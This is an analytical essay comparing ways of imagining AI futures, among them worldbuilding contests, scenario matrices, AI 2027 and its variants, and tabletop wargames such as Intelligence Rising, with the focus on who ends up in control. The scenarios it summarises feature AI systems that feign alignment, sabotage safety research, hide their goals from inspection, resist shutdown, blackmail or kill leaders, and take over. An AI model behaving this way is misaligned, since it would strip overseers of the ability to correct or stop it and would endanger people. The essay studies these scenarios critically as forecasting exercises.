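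The two endings then diverge because the AI systems have different goals. In "The cognitive revolution", the systems look after people fairly well and consult them regularly, though some now divert resources to mathematical problems that interest them. In "Loss of control", the systems turn out to have been pretending. They kill or blackmail political leaders, then build a successor called Descendent, which confines people to comfortable reserves. The second ending is much worse, but in both, people have already given up most of their control before the endings diverge.

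### The contest's winning worlds

Seven Cambridge researchers shared second prize for *Core Central*. *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a summary from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where several of them worked, describes a central AGI hosted on a supercomputer under an unclaimed part of Antarctica. The AGI directs a hierarchy of continental, regional and specialised systems called Cores. People mostly deal with Avatars, cheerful machines that work as teachers, doctors and diplomats.

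In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast series, the team explained that governments in this world adopt the system because it is useful, that its choices are fair to all member countries, and that other countries join when they see the benefits. Nobody sets out to unify the world, but as the timeline ends, the countries are about to vote on a full merger. They therefore still have legal authority, but the AGI has been steering them towards this vote, sometimes by unpopular means. When the interviewer asked how one system could serve countries whose interests conflict, a team member was not sure how to answer.

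The main safeguard is a United Nations agency whose officers check that Core Central takes many cultures and values into account. An AI system created this agency, and some of the officers are Avatars, which receive instructions from the Cores, so it's hard to see how those officers could act as an independent check. The team preferred a single AGI because two powerful systems with slightly different values might fight. That fear is reasonable, but a world with one system has no other supplier, and having another supplier saved Europe in "The agent economy".

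In *Hall of Mirrors*, which won a third prize, almost no one has access to AGI. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, holds the only one, called Siren, and monitors even the people who hear its music. Michael Vassar, who supplied most of the vision for this world, told the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* series that letting Siren have more than the tiniest influence would end the world almost immediately. Narrower AI tools do nearly everything else. They could replace most office workers, but those workers keep their jobs for political and personal reasons.

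Four American companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart) are almost the only institutions that can still organise anything on a large scale. Elected officials mainly influence their own supporters and no longer bother to legislate. Ownership is obscure too, because cryptocurrency hides so much wealth that kidnapping rings keep some of the best records of who owns what. The fifth question is the hardest to answer for this world, because the economy does run on people's consent, but AI products draw them into separate media bubbles from childhood and largely decide what they will want. Vassar describes this as a fairly benign form of mind control.

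He explains that DeepMind has no rivals because most people can't tell the narrow tools from real AGI, so hardly anyone funds AGI. But someone must also make DeepMind keep Siren locked up, and a government that no longer legislates seems unlikely to manage that.

The first prize went to World-281. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner describes it as a future in which a superintelligent AI designs a fungus to live inside people and improve their health, and humanity debates its future in hive minds orbiting the sun. In the comments, the winner mentions an appendix that is harsher about the entry's own proposals. The appendix is unusually frank about what the world leaves unexplained.

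In the entry's plan, researchers first learn to read the internal language in which an AGI stores its knowledge. They then ask the AGI what it expects to happen if they release it, such as whether anything like humans will be living anywhere like Earth in 100 years. If the answer is no, they take it to world leaders. Frightened governments then form an alliance that every advanced AI institution has to join, and the alliance builds a safe AGI called Peace, which combines the wishes of every human being.

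The winner's biggest doubt is about the confession. An AGI that foresaw the inspection could build an outer mind that sincerely believes itself friendly, and hide a smaller one with the original goals inside it. The winner doesn't know how to prevent this, but replies that the method only has to work some of the time, because its purpose is to scare leaders into acting. That's a fair defence of the first half of the plan, but not of the second, where the alliance has to know that Peace is safe before switching it on.

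In the appendix, the winner also takes back the entry's political settlement, in which the alliance agrees on how to combine everyone's preferences after only a week of relaxed discussion. The winner admits that this was partly a joke, written to avoid predicting endless deadlock. Yet the agreement is effectively that world's constitution, since it determines whose wishes prevail when they conflict. The winner also wonders whether the rules should allow the majority to disempower people who want to cause suffering or kill everyone. Someone would have to decide who those people are, which would give them a great deal of control over everyone else.

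### How the Centre for Future Generations chose its worlds

The Centre for Future Generations describes the method behind its scenario project, *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, as blended. Like Haqq-Misra and colleagues, its team used morphological analysis, and it added expert review and a good deal of its own judgement. The team doesn't claim that others could replicate the process.

The team began with 25 parameters that might change major policy decisions and cut them to nine that seemed as independent of one another as possible. Each is a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced models. The nine questions have 2^9 = 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations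 it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. Twenty experts, none directly affiliated with industry, gave feedback on the drafts.

The team considered an AI arms race unrealistic unless AI was already speeding up AI research. This one judgement rules out every combination of answers that has an arms race without that speedup. The other seven of the nine answers can vary freely, so it removes 2^7 = 128 combinations, a quarter of the total.

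The nine parameters specify little about who holds control. One records whether a single developer is at least a year ahead, but the answer is "yes" whether that developer is a private company, a government or a group of countries, so it doesn't distinguish between very different owners of the most powerful AI. None of the nine directly covers whether society still depends on human work, because the team classed job losses as a consequence of other parameters and dropped them. The team mostly specified who holds control in the stories it wrote afterwards.

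The table applies the five questions to six of the worlds. A dash means the builders' accounts of the world don't give a clear answer.

| World | Legal authority | Owner of computers and models | Whose instructions AI follows | Who can stop or replace it | Dependence on labour and consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Central | National governments, about to vote on merging | — | The central AGI's, with a UN agency checking | — | Less need for labour; countries still vote |
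| Hall of Mirrors | Elected governments, mostly in name | DeepMind for the AGI; many suppliers for narrow AI | DeepMind's for the AGI; product designers' for the rest | DeepMind, while the quarantine holds | People keep their jobs; AI products shape their consent |
| World-281 | A global alliance | The alliance | Everyone's combined wishes | — | — |
| Silicon blackmail | The EU and its member states | American firms | Users', while the firms provide the service | Either side can stop it; Europe can't replace it | Still high |
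| The cognitive revolution | Governments, with a world government emerging | Two leading companies, plus anyone running open models | Partly the AI systems' own | — | Little need for labour; AI consults people |
| Loss of control | None that binds the AI | The AI systems | Their own | Nobody | None |

The fourth question gets the weakest answers, because writing a world where AI behaves well is much easier than saying what people would do if it stopped behaving well.

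### Why counting worlds does not give odds

AI systems seize power in one of the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings, but this doesn't mean a seizure has a 10 per cent chance, because the number of endings reflects editorial choices. A second version of "Loss of control" would have raised the count to two out of eleven, or 18 per cent, without making the real future more dangerous. "Arms race" originally led to war, and the team added a tense peace after hearing from its experts. The team also left out futures where powerful open models cause no large-scale harm. It didn't think these unlikely, but misuse mattered more to policymakers and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. The team considered assigning likelihoods and decided not to.

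The contest entries are an even worse sample, because the Future of Life Institute let entrants be as hopeful as they liked. A tally would also count *Hall of Mirrors* as a forecast of a world run by companies, even though Vassar thinks there is a more than 70 per cent chance that the system he describes would collapse before reaching the state he depicts.

How often a future appears in the entries depends on more than its probability. As an invented example, suppose companies end up in control with a probability of 80 per cent and the public with a probability of 20 per cent, but authors are four times as willing to write about public control because it makes a more hopeful story. The two kinds of world then appear in the ratio 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 4, which is 0.8 to 0.8, so half of the entries show the public in control. To work out the odds from the entries, we would need to know how willing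 authors are to write each kind of world, and nobody has measured that. The contest's rules excluded dystopias, so the willingness to write them is close to zero, and we could not estimate their probability from any number of entries.

More entries wouldn't help much if their authors shared the same views. Two members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, were among the experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations. If both groups' scenarios feature AI systems that speed up AI research, that agreement partly reflects the views of the same people.

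## Writing a future in dated steps

The AI Futures Project builds its worlds by writing forward from the present to find out who ends up in control, whereas the Centre for Future Generations chooses a combination of answers and writes a story to fit it.

To write a dated scenario, an author describes the first period, perhaps the next six months, then asks what each government, company and AI system that could act would do given everything that has happened so far. The answers become the next period, and the author repeats the question until the story ends. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* this way. They were not aiming for any particular ending, and they scrapped the story and started again many times before they had one they found plausible.

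Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, goes through its plot in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk. By early 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has AI systems that can do nearly all of its coding. China responds by stealing the weights of OpenBrain's model, which puts China only a few months behind. Later that year, OpenBrain's staff find signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research. A company with a two-year lead could stop to investigate, but OpenBrain can't stop for long without risking its lead. The theft therefore narrows the choice about who will control the AI months before anyone has to make that choice.

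An author who chooses the most likely event at every step will leave out extraordinary events, even when at least one is likely over the whole period. Lifland gives the example of a 3 per cent chance each month of something extraordinary. In any one month, the most likely outcome is that nothing extraordinary happens, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97^33, or about 63 per cent. Lifland thinks his team probably included too few wild events, though he adds that each one would have given critics an easy target.

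### A workshop in five stages

In 2024 Lifland helped run a workshop where participants wrote their own scenarios. According to *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024), each participant first wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. They then reviewed, discussed and revised their scenarios in groups of three, and in the last session continued however they liked.

The reviewers' guiding questions were about what they would expect if they had watched a person's scenario come true up to stage 2: when superintelligence would arrive, how likely people would be to lose power, and how likely the future would be to be good. Each answer is a conditional forecast, so a reviewer can give one without believing that the first two stages will happen.

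The answers can also show where the turning point of a story is. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of people losing power at 20 per cent after stage 1, 25 per cent after stage 2 and 70 per cent after stage 3. That reviewer thinks something in stage 3 largely decides the outcome. If the writer thinks stage 1 had already decided it, they have found a disagreement that they might have missed in a general argument about AI.

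Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey said the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop mostly got people to do something they had wanted to do anyway.

That makes the survey hard to learn from, because people who already want to write a scenario will probably be glad to have written one, whether or not their forecasts became more accurate. To test whether the workshop improved accuracy, the organisers would need forecasts from before and after it, outcomes to score them against, and a similar group who spent the day on something else. The preference for writing is also weak evidence, since hearing that your scenario doesn't hold together can be useful without being enjoyable.

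Romeo Dean, another author of *AI 2027*, ran a version with a co-organiser for members of AISST, a student group. They dropped the questions about superintelligence and doom, and asked for forecasts of seven AI benchmarks on 31 January 2025. They thought dropping those questions was an improvement, but would have used only about three benchmarks. Their version is easier to score, but it omits the questions most relevant to control.

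### From a blog post to *AI 2027*

Before *AI 2027*, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written another dated scenario, a 2021 blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like* that covered 2022 to 2026. Scott Alexander, who later worked with him, claims in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo got it all right, then lists some exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

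That sounds like a good record for a five-year forecast, but the assessment comes from a collaborator, and people remember the post because it did well. A fair test would also score the other AI scenarios from 2021, including the forgotten ones. The post's success is little evidence that the method can forecast who holds control, because the post ends before the years in which AI systems take over in Kokotajlo's later scenario.

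Lifland wrote the first draft of the new scenario in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined them about six months later, Dean handled computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, hundreds of people reviewed drafts, and the authors drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises.

Five supporting forecasts accompany the story. They cover computing power, when AI reaches various milestones (the timelines forecast), how quickly it goes from automated coding to superintelligence (the takeoff forecast), what goals AI systems would have, and how well companies protect their models. Lifland told AXRP that the story was only partly based on these forecasts. The compute forecast came early and went more or less straight into the story. For the AI's goals, the authors wrote out several hypotheses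 and used the one they thought most likely, though he recalls giving it only 10 or 20 per cent. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story to 2028 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise the two served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning.

When the writing began, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI. By publication his median had slipped to 2028, but the whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Both can hold because the most likely year can come before the median. If the chance of AGI is 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, and 10 per cent in each of the next two years, with the other 45 per cent spread over later years or never, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2030. A title with one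 year in it can't convey this difference, and Lifland accepts that the title helped to fix readers' attention on 2027.

### Who holds control in the two endings

The story splits late in 2027, when a committee of government officials and company leaders has to decide whether OpenBrain should slow down.

In the race ending, they vote to continue. OpenBrain's misaligned AI systems now do all the research, so they build successors that share their goals. These successors spread through the company, the government and the economy. The United States and China make a deal to merge their AI systems, but China's are misaligned too. By 2030 people may still have to approve decisions but have no real power to refuse. The AI then kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

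People lose control well before the killing. Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, and for the next two years life goes on much as if people were still in charge. The deaths are also less central to the forecast than they may seem. People would have lost control even if misaligned AI spared them, and Lifland considers it less than 50 per cent likely that it would kill all humans, since keeping them alive would take very few of its resources.

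In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of developing AI and ends up with an aligned system, although nobody has time to verify this. Even in this hopeful ending, the public isn't in control. The government has partly nationalised AI, and a small oversight committee that includes OpenBrain's chief executive directs the world's most powerful system. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a follow-up for the AI Futures Project, Kastner (2025) concedes that such an extreme concentration of power is undesirable.

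The authors tried for a while to write a happy ending that would still work if alignment took much longer than two or three months to solve, but they couldn't find believable politics for such a long slowdown. Lifland thinks this was valuable to learn. It shows how much the published happy ending depends on luck, but as evidence about the world, it is limited to what a few authors found believable in 2024 and 2025.

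### Changing the assumptions

Kastner keeps the dates and OpenBrain's commanding lead, but assumes instead that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, and that the chief executive is hungry for power. The chief executive secretly makes OpenBrain's AI loyal to himself before the government sets up its oversight committee. The committee still votes and the president stays in office, but the chief executive makes the important decisions.

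In the slowdown ending, aligned AI rescues humanity, but in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* it produces a dictator. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent if AI itself doesn't take over. Assuming, for illustration, a 50 per cent chance of avoiding an AI takeover, the overall range would be 1 to 10 per cent. A sceptical reader of the scenario on the forum LessWrong guessed, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation of public opinion could multiply the odds of success by ten at most, which would still leave them low if they were tiny to begin with.

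Kastner also points out that an observer couldn't tell this coup from one in which the AI is using the chief executive and will later turn on him. The third of the five questions is whose instructions the AI systems follow. Kastner can answer it because he wrote the story, but the people in it, including the chief executive, could not.

In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld changes the size of OpenBrain's lead, putting two American rivals only a month behind. OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists attempts to shut it down. After a crisis that nearly ends in war, three AI systems agree to divide the universe beyond Earth. A misaligned Chinese system gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and the last quarter goes to Elara-3, an aligned American system acting for the United States and its allies. People keep Earth, under a world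 government led by the United States.

Veld kept the dates fixed because changing too much at once would make the analysis less clear. But he also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion more important, so we can't attribute the three-way split to the close race alone. Kokotajlo thought the events were a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he took them seriously because similar things happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He also admitted a flaw in his own slowdown ending, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down.

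In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the long slowdown scenario that it had earlier failed to write. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI companies have to publish their research, so competitors in several countries catch up and nobody has a monopoly. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explains that new data centres would be destroyed if the deal broke down, so that nobody could restart the race with far more computing power than before. The group puts the chance of this plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent.

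| Scenario | Main assumption | Who holds control at the end |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | The committee votes to continue with misaligned AI | The AI systems |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The committee votes to slow down, and alignment works | A small committee of officials and company leaders |
| Kastner's scenario | AI is aligned, but nobody can check its goals | OpenBrain's chief executive |
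| Veld's scenario | Rivals are close behind, and Agent-4 resists shutdown | Three AI systems, one of them acting for the United States and its allies |
| *AI 2040* | The United States and China verify a slowdown | Many companies and governments |

In about 15 months, one small group wrote scenarios with five different holders of control. The scenarios suggest what to watch, such as the size of the leading company's lead and whether outsiders can check an AI system's goals, but they don't show how likely each of the five is to end up in control.

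The list still has gaps. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog asked for a version in which the president, rather than the chief executive, seizes power, and another in which the members of the oversight committee turn on one another. A reader of *AI 2040* noticed that the American government never takes over the AI companies, although it has the legal means and voters might well approve.

### Marking the first year

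People can check the early steps of a dated scenario before its final date arrives. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, but they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after its publication in April 2025 and ends 33 months after. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they estimate mid-2028 to mid-2030.

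The results behind the 65 per cent figure varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Growth in computing power mostly kept pace with the scenario.

The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 per cent, but seven of them were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't think that category deserves almost half the weight, so they averaged within categories first. That is reasonable, but they were grading their own work, and other graders could defend a different choice.

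One of the graders reported in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario since the grading. Kokotajlo now expects faster progress too. In February his median for full automation of coding was 2029, but by late July he had told Rodriguez and Cox that he expected AI to automate all AI research, which is harder, by the end of 2028.

Some grades depend on which version of a prediction is checked. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Over the year, progress on this measure ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in their published graph, which contained an error.

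The scenario's forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research did badly for a different reason. After the scenario was published, METR ran a randomised trial in which programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that they had set the starting point for early 2025 too high. They estimated that the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the year.

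One result from the first year does bear on control. The scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the graders put the real lead at zero to two months. So far, the evidence fits the close race where Veld's bargain starts better than the commanding lead that Kastner's coup needs, but it doesn't test whether a close race would end as Veld describes.

Nobody can grade the endings yet. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong noted that benchmark scores and revenue can be graded, but claims about alignment can't be until something goes wrong. This problem could last for years, because both endings of *AI 2027* include capable and apparently obedient AI systems in 2028, along with an agreement between the United States and China. Someone living in that year would find it very hard to tell which ending they were in, and so whether people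 were still in control.

### The timeline model and its critics

The pseudonymous critic titotal attacked the mathematics of the timelines forecast, including the assumption that growth in the length of tasks AI can do might speed up. As an invented example, suppose AI can do one-hour tasks and this length doubles every four months. Reaching tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes 11 doublings, or 44 months. If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the 11 doublings take about 27 months.

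The second curve also reaches an infinite task length after 40 months, because its infinitely many doublings take a total of 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. This date would be the same even if AI had started with one-minute tasks. A few years of data may fit both curves tolerably well, so the forecast date can depend more on the choice of curve than on the data.

Lifland told AXRP that titotal made some good points about the model, and that the team had adjusted it in response. He added that another reader, Peter Johnson, had pointed out problems earlier. He rejected titotal's arguments against this kind of exercise as a whole as too dismissive. The team can also point out that the story's date didn't come from the model, so faults in the model don't discredit the story. But this also means the model gives the date less support than a reader would expect from something published alongside it.

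Better benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle the matter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the scores mean. It gives Lifland and the company Mechanize as an example. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) challenges the scenario more directly, calling it "way off" and predicting that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. We can soon check that prediction, although people may disagree about what counts as "meaningfully".

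### One vivid story

A single vivid story can also keep readers from considering others. The authors chose a vivid scenario because they hoped it would feel more real than an abstract argument and that more people would finish it. The Star's opinion column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described the scenario as essentially well-researched science fiction. The scenario reached a large audience, which according to Axios' *First look* (2026) included the American vice president, JD Vance.

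Lifland says he and his coauthors wrote a second ending for *AI 2027* partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They also offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario. He was disappointed by how few good ones appeared, given how much attention theirs received, and readers who wanted a rival story had little to choose from. This doesn't prove that *AI 2027* discouraged others from writing scenarios, since the team wrote it because they could find so few detailed ones.

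The group's own follow-ups fill only part of the gap. Kastner and Veld reuse OpenBrain, its AI systems and the year 2027, so they change the outcome much more than the premises. In some scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, AI progress levels off and the focus shifts to narrower systems.

Lifland's median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, but he thinks there is about a one in five chance that it takes ten or more. He told AXRP that slow takeoffs are in some cases harder to analyse, and that they feel less pressing because people will have time to deal with them later. Setting priorities this way is sensible if the main danger is a sudden takeover, but less so if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people could lose control gradually, because by the time the problem looked pressing, people might no longer have the power to deal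 with it.

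## Playing out the future in roles

An author who writes every actor's part can make one of them give in to suit the plot. Kokotajlo admitted doing this with the misaligned AI in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. A person playing that AI would probably have fought back.

In a tabletop exercise, each actor is played by someone who wants that actor to succeed. Players can make incompatible moves, as when a president nationalises a company in the same month that its chief executive moves the research abroad. They also don't see one another's secret moves. Control can therefore pass from one player to another without anyone planning it, and the player who has lost it may not notice for several turns.

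Some evidence suggests that acting out a conflict helps people predict it. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that experts and novices forecast the decisions in a conflict very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's place. Groups who took on the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to the real decisions. An exercise about advanced AI is harder, though, because someone may have to play a kind of actor that nobody has encountered.

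### One turn

Avin and his colleagues developed Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. The invented turn below roughly follows the game's later rules. The four teams are the American and Chinese governments, Google's parent company Alphabet and the Chinese company Tencent.

The facilitator first briefs the players on their organisations and the state of the world. The year is 2030, Alphabet leads in research, and global stability is 6 out of 10.

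Next the teams negotiate. Alphabet asks Washington to pay for safety research, while Washington and Beijing discuss a pact against autonomous weapons.

Each team then commits to two policy actions and decides how to use its researchers, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep any of these choices secret. For example, Alphabet announces a safety project while secretly putting five units of research staff on the next generation of AI, and China signs the pact in public while secretly trying to break into Alphabet's computers. Because each team has only two policy actions, a government that uses one on an election and one on Taiwan has none left for AI.

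The facilitator then adjudicates, deciding what follows from the moves. Research outcomes depend on dice, with one die for each unit of staff. If Alphabet needs at least one six, five dice give it a chance of 1 − (5/6)^5, or about 60 per cent, and this time it succeeds. The facilitator compares the two teams' cyber power and rolls again to decide the break-in, and China gets in.

Finally, the facilitator announces the new state of the world, with a safety project, a signed pact and slightly higher stability. The facilitator also privately tells Alphabet that its research worked, and China that it has a copy. China can now decide whether to build the next generation of AI, a decision only Alphabet could make at the start of the turn. The Alphabet team goes into the next negotiation believing it still has a lead.

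### From free play to written rules

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as an exercise with hardly any rules. By the time of their 2020 paper, Avin and colleagues had tested the game at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. In the unstructured games, players chose their own roles and could try anything. A game usually lasted four to eight turns, each covering a year or two.

Players were supposed to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten was supposed to be one the player thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening. This rule addresses Lifland's worry that his own scenario had too few wild events.

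The games had no rules for outcomes, so the results "depended heavily" on the facilitator's own model of the world. In one game, three players acting as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU arrived at a 2035 in which unemployment was 17.1 per cent but most people were content because of a basic income and other social services. AGI existed, and sources in the story were between 25 and 75 per cent confident that it was safe. The players influenced this world, but the facilitator decided how fast technology advanced and what the players' actions achieved. Another facilitator could have ruled that the same unemployment rate brought down a government.

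After each game, the facilitator reveals the hidden facts and asks the players to record any rulings they disagree with. This can expose the facilitator's blind spots, but too late to change that game.

Avin and colleagues then wrote rules. In a version for eight players, the roles were the leaders and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and AI lab heads of Alphabet and Tencent. A "technology tree" specified which advances depended on which others, and dice decided whether research succeeded. Later versions added scores for military, cyber and soft power, conditions for each team to win, and conditions under which everyone loses.

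Written rules make a game depend less on one person's opinions during play. Somebody still had to choose the tree's branches and their odds, but players can read the rules and dispute them. Other exercises use a separate panel of adjudicators, which wargamers call a white cell, or a matrix for scoring each action by the resources behind it.

The rules still left many decisions to the facilitator. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report small differences in how facilitators ran the game, for example when a government nationalised a company or when they had to decide how safe an advanced AI system was. These differences are important for the question of control, because the first ruling determines who owns the AI and the second determines whether it does what its owner wants.

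### What the facilitators learned from 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games of Intelligence Rising, almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Three of the authors had facilitated the games. A fourth gave each facilitator their own completed forms from earlier games and asked all three to list their answers to three questions separately. The facilitators then grouped the answers together, which produced twelve themes for the question about recurring storylines and behaviour.

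Players usually split into national blocs. Those playing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often spent most of the game around the same table without being told to. American companies were more likely than Chinese ones to deceive their government. When American companies and their government formed a partnership, the companies often kept the final decision on deploying the most advanced AI, while the government had the armed force to protect them.

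Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events, and late in a game it could wipe out a lead a team had spent years building. In quite a few games, the bloc behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In others, more than one team reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Agreements to slow down or build advanced AI jointly were rare, and when the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it was complying, usually at least one was not.

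Some of these patterns come partly from the rules. Governments were nearly always slow to respond to AI, but the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. American governments found it harder than China to nationalise companies, but facilitators made them pass extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or legal challenges. When several teams deploy the most advanced AI, each rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had a 70 per cent chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance of avoiding a bad ending would be 70 per cent with one team, 49 per cent with two and 34 per cent with three. A race would look dangerous under this rule even if every team behaved equally responsibly.

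These assumptions are all defensible, but the game can't confirm them because they are built into it. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) claims that the project validates the growing alarm about runaway competition. That goes too far, because the designers built the game to resemble a race.

No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns. This result is harder to attribute to the rules, since the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many players already knew about the risks. The setting may still have mattered, because the choice comes at the end of the game. A team that waits gives up its chance to win and doesn't find out what would have happened, while a team that deploys an unsafe system only loses a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that players sometimes paused development before reaching this level, and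 that those games often went better. If players' willingness to pause development but not to delay deployment held outside the game, it would be an important finding about control.

The game is a poor test of whether the public could end up in control. In the early free-form games, actors who could neither build advanced AI nor govern it directly had few options and little influence on the outcome. The later games have no team for them, and American voters appear mainly as a dice roll every two turns, adjusted for things like unrest and the economy. Players also tended to reject the idea that a single company could become rich enough to capture the future. The facilitators weren't sure whether the players were being realistic or failing to imagine it, and they pointed to the East India Company as a precedent for such a company.

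Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they regularly compared notes, so their views aren't independent. They filled in forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied mostly on memory for the rest. Their players tended to be young, educated and affluent Europeans and North Americans. One of the twelve themes is that China acts more consistently than the United States to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but this describes how such players imagine China. The facilitators noticed that many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other.

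### Giving the AI a player

In Intelligence Rising, teams own the AI, and a dice roll decides whether it is safe. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a player takes the role of the AI. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is Adler's account of playing that role, while others played people with influence over AI and a member of the *AI 2027* team facilitated. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months. AI abilities advanced at the pace set out in *AI 2027*, so players could change who controlled the AI but could not discover that it improved more slowly than that scenario assumes.

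The AI player starts by rolling dice to determine the AI's goals. The possibilities include aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. This is a good way to handle uncertainty about the AI's goals because dice can also produce the less likely ones, whereas *AI 2027* had to pick the likeliest.

The share of games the AI wins therefore also depends on the odds set for the dice. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI takes over in 80 per cent of games when its goals are misaligned and 10 per cent when they are aligned. If the dice produce misaligned goals 70 per cent of the time, the AI takes over in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59 per cent of games. If they do so 30 per cent of the time, it takes over in 31 per cent, with no change in how anyone plays. Reporting the results separately for each kind of goal, as conditional forecasts, is more informative.

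Adler also points out that he is not a superintelligence, and that a real one would probably make better plans. The facilitator can compensate by ruling that the AI's moves work better than the player could have made them work. But nobody at the table can demonstrate superhuman persuasion, so whether the AI persuades the president depends on what the players and the facilitator already believe about persuasion.

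Other groups can reuse the format. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* kept the roles for governments and AI companies but added meat producers, animal advocates and funders, and ran four rounds in three hours. The organisers assigned roles according to what people already knew, which should help with a weakness Avin and colleagues saw in their own game. Many of their players had some idea what an American president wants but not what the head of an AI laboratory wants.

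### Two games with opposite results

One participant has described playing two versions of the AI Futures exercise. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the participant expects in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and humans easily kept control. In the second, China was the worried and competent power, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players behaved roughly as people expect the real actors to, and the AI systems won easily.

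The participant attributes this to bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China gains from almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. China lacks this leverage when it proposes the deal, because it has less computing power and fewer countries will follow it. In the game, it couldn't win over even economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. China put all its resources into catching up and still had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about the risk of a takeover.

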